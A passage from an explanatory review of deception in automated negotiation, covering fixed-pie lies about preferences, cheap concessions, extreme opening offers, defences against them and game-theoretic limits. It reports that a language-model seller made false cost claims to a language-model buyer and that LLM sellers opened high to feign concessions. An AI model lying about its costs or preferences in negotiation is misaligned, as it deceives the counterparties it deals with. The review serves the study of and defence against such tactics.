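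One model was trained to mislead less when persuading a buyer to visit a house. It scored 0.11 for deception, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, but it also scored lower on the task itself, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

More recent models also make false claims. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation in which Claude Sonnet 5 sold GPT-5.1 an item that cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The seller rejected a price of 23.3, falsely claiming that its cost was higher, and made counteroffers of 45 and 34. In its reasoning, the buyer treated the seller's false claims about cost as evidence. This single conversation was chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

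Checking statements for lies would not catch a supplier that misleads through its offers. *PieArena* (2026), for example, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker presents something false as a concrete fact. A supplier that offers (0.75, 1) has not claimed anything about its weights.

### Cheap concessions and extreme openings

An opponent can also exploit a reciprocating agent without misleading it about weights, by giving up something it does not want. Suppose the supplier cares only about price. It opens at (1, 1) and then concedes one step at a time on delivery. Each step leaves its own utility unchanged and raises the buyer's by 1/6. A buyer that gives up as much as it gains lowers its demand by 1/6 each time, and after three steps it accepts (1, 0.25). The supplier gets its best possible outcome and the buyer gets 1/2. Opening at (1, 0) would have given the supplier the same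 utility, but the buyer would then have had no concession to repay.

This tactic defeats MiCRO, which only counts offers, and agents that measure concessions by their own gain. A buyer that measures the supplier's loss is safe if it has the right weights, because it calculates that the supplier has given up nothing. However, a buyer that takes its weights from the ranking formula would still calculate a loss of at least 1/12 per step for this supplier.

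When both sides want the same thing on an issue, a negotiator can fake a concession by pretending to want the opposite, then "giving in" and asking for something in return. Gratch and colleagues credit this tactic to O'Connor and Carnevale. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* analyses a related lie between agents that share the work of reaching their goals. One agent claims that a shared goal matters mainly to the other, and that the other should therefore do more of the work.

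Extreme openings exploit matching rules because these rules respond to changes between offers. In the earlier example of absolute tit-for-tat, a seller that opened at 300 met the buyer at 200, but opening at 400 would have raised the meeting point to 250. With relative tit-for-tat, the same change raises it from about 173 to 200. Measuring concessions in utility does not help, whether the agent uses its own gain or the opponent's estimated loss, because retreating from an absurd demand counts as a concession either way. An agent that aims at the Nash point is better protected, since matching never takes it below its Nash utility.

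In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a language-model seller with a cost of 40 opened at 80 so that it could "appear to make significant concessions". The buyer, who could pay at most 60, suspected a tactic and countered with 40. But if the two had then matched each other's concessions exactly, they would have met at 60, and the seller would have taken the entire gain.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models that did not know their opponent's reservation price made opening offers beyond it in about two thirds of trials. Models that knew it opened more moderately and conceded more, so the information did not get them a better price. Not knowing the reservation price could even be an advantage against an opponent that matches concessions.

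### Defences and their costs

A buyer that suspects a fixed-pie lie can test it, as Gratch and colleagues suggest, by proposing a different deal that should be worth the same to the supplier if the supplier is telling the truth. When the supplier proposes (1, 0.25), the buyer can reply with (0, 0.75). Both offers are worth 1/2 to the buyer, and both would be worth 1/2 to a supplier that cared more about delivery. The second is worth only 1/4 to the real supplier, which must either accept a bad deal or refuse and cast doubt on its claim. The test takes one round. It isn't conclusive, because an honest supplier may also refuse if it can't sell at the lowest price.

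The buyer can also estimate what each proposal is worth and look for signs of deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) does this for the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate in conversation and often betray each other. Its program extracts proposals from players' messages and calculates their value. It detects human deception with high precision when it combines these values with features of the text. The program can estimate the values from the state of the game, but a buyer has to estimate the supplier's utility from offers that may themselves be misleading.

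A reservation value limits the damage but does not prevent it. In the example, the buyer has a reservation value of 0, so it has no reason to refuse a deal worth 1/2. A minimum of 0.6 would block the lie, but a supplier that really was delivery-heavy could then get at most 0.4 and might refuse. A high minimum makes more sense when the agent has a good alternative. In *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) developed a bidding strategy that takes the alternative into account, since an agent with a good one loses less if the talks fail and can aim higher. The agent in *ASTRA* enforces its limit by leaving if its partner twice offers less than the agent's alternative is worth, despite a warning.

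Another defence is for the agent to match only gains in its own utility and ignore the opponent's weights. False weights then cannot affect the size of the agent's concessions, but concessions that lose the opponent little utility still can. The agent must also drop its Nash target, which depends on the estimated weights. In the example, a buyer that gives up as much utility as it gains accepts (1, 0.25) even from an honest supplier, so it loses as much utility with this defence as it would from the lie.

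A buyer can instead give less weight to evidence that is easy to fake, such as statements and offers the buyer was never likely to accept. Raising σ does this for offers, but it slows learning from honest offers just as much. The program in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* applies such discounts selectively. It treats a message as uninformative once the opponent has repeated it for three rounds, and it reduces its own concessions by 30% against an opponent that has stalled.

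The online essay *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes ensuring that an agent never gains more from an unfair demand than from a fair one. A buyer that considers (1, 0) fair could accept (1, 0.25) only 85% of the time. The supplier would then expect 0.64, less than the 0.67 it would get from the fair deal, but the buyer would run a 15% risk of no agreement. The rule fails if the supplier can try again with another buyer. It also cannot stop a successful fixed-pie lie, because the buyer then believes that (1, 0.25) is fair.

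### When both sides misrepresent their preferences

Results in game theory suggest that a rule nobody can manipulate is hard to find. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (Barzanti and Mastroleo, 2012) proves that, within a broad class of two-party methods, a party that knows the other's utility function can manipulate any method that always leads to a Pareto-efficient agreement. This includes methods that aim at the Nash point. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that a party can gain by lying under the Nash rule even if every item is worth either 0 or 1 to each party.

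*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes how a party can gain from small lies under a rule that equalises utilities, by understating the value of what it receives and exaggerating the value of what it gives up. The supplier in the example does this when it understates the importance of price and exaggerates that of delivery.

The buyer has the same incentive to lie. If only the buyer lies, by claiming to care most about price, it can get 3/4 at (0.75, 0) and leave the supplier with 1/2. If both lie and each believes the other, the supplier appears to care most about late delivery and the buyer about a low price. The Nash point then seems to be at (0, 1), where each party gets its way only on the issue it values less.

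| | Buyer is honest | Buyer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is honest | Supplier 2/3, buyer 2/3 | Supplier 1/2, buyer 3/4 |
| Supplier lies | Supplier 3/4, buyer 1/2 | Supplier 1/3, buyer 1/3 |

Both would prefer (1, 0), but proposing it would contradict what they have claimed. A party does better by lying if its opponent is honest, but not if the opponent also lies, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the better choice. If the parties decide independently, there is an equilibrium in which each lies with probability 1/3 and averages 0.61, less than the 0.67 each would get if both were always honest.

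Mutual lying does not always leave the parties worse off. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies people who set the goals of learning programs that play on their behalf. In two-player games with two actions each and opposed interests, a player can often gain by misreporting its utilities to its own program. But when both players choose their reports strategically, they get the same utilities as if both had told the truth. A negotiation over several issues differs because the parties have joint gains that mutual lying could lose them.

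Neither Tykhonov nor Baarslag and colleagues proved that their reciprocating strategies are equilibrium strategies, meaning that an opponent who knows the strategy could do no better than to use it too. The example suggests that they are not, at least without a defence against false weights. A single negotiation also lacks the future rounds that protect tit-for-tat in Axelrod's game, though repeated business can restore some of this protection. Gratch and colleagues point out that a liar who is caught may lose later deals, and that customers who have heard different lies from the same company can compare what they were told.

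A party that fears exploitation could keep its priorities secret instead of lying about them, but secrecy can also leave it worse off. If the supplier and the buyer both hide their weights and settle at the midpoint on each issue, they each get 1/2 instead of 2/3.
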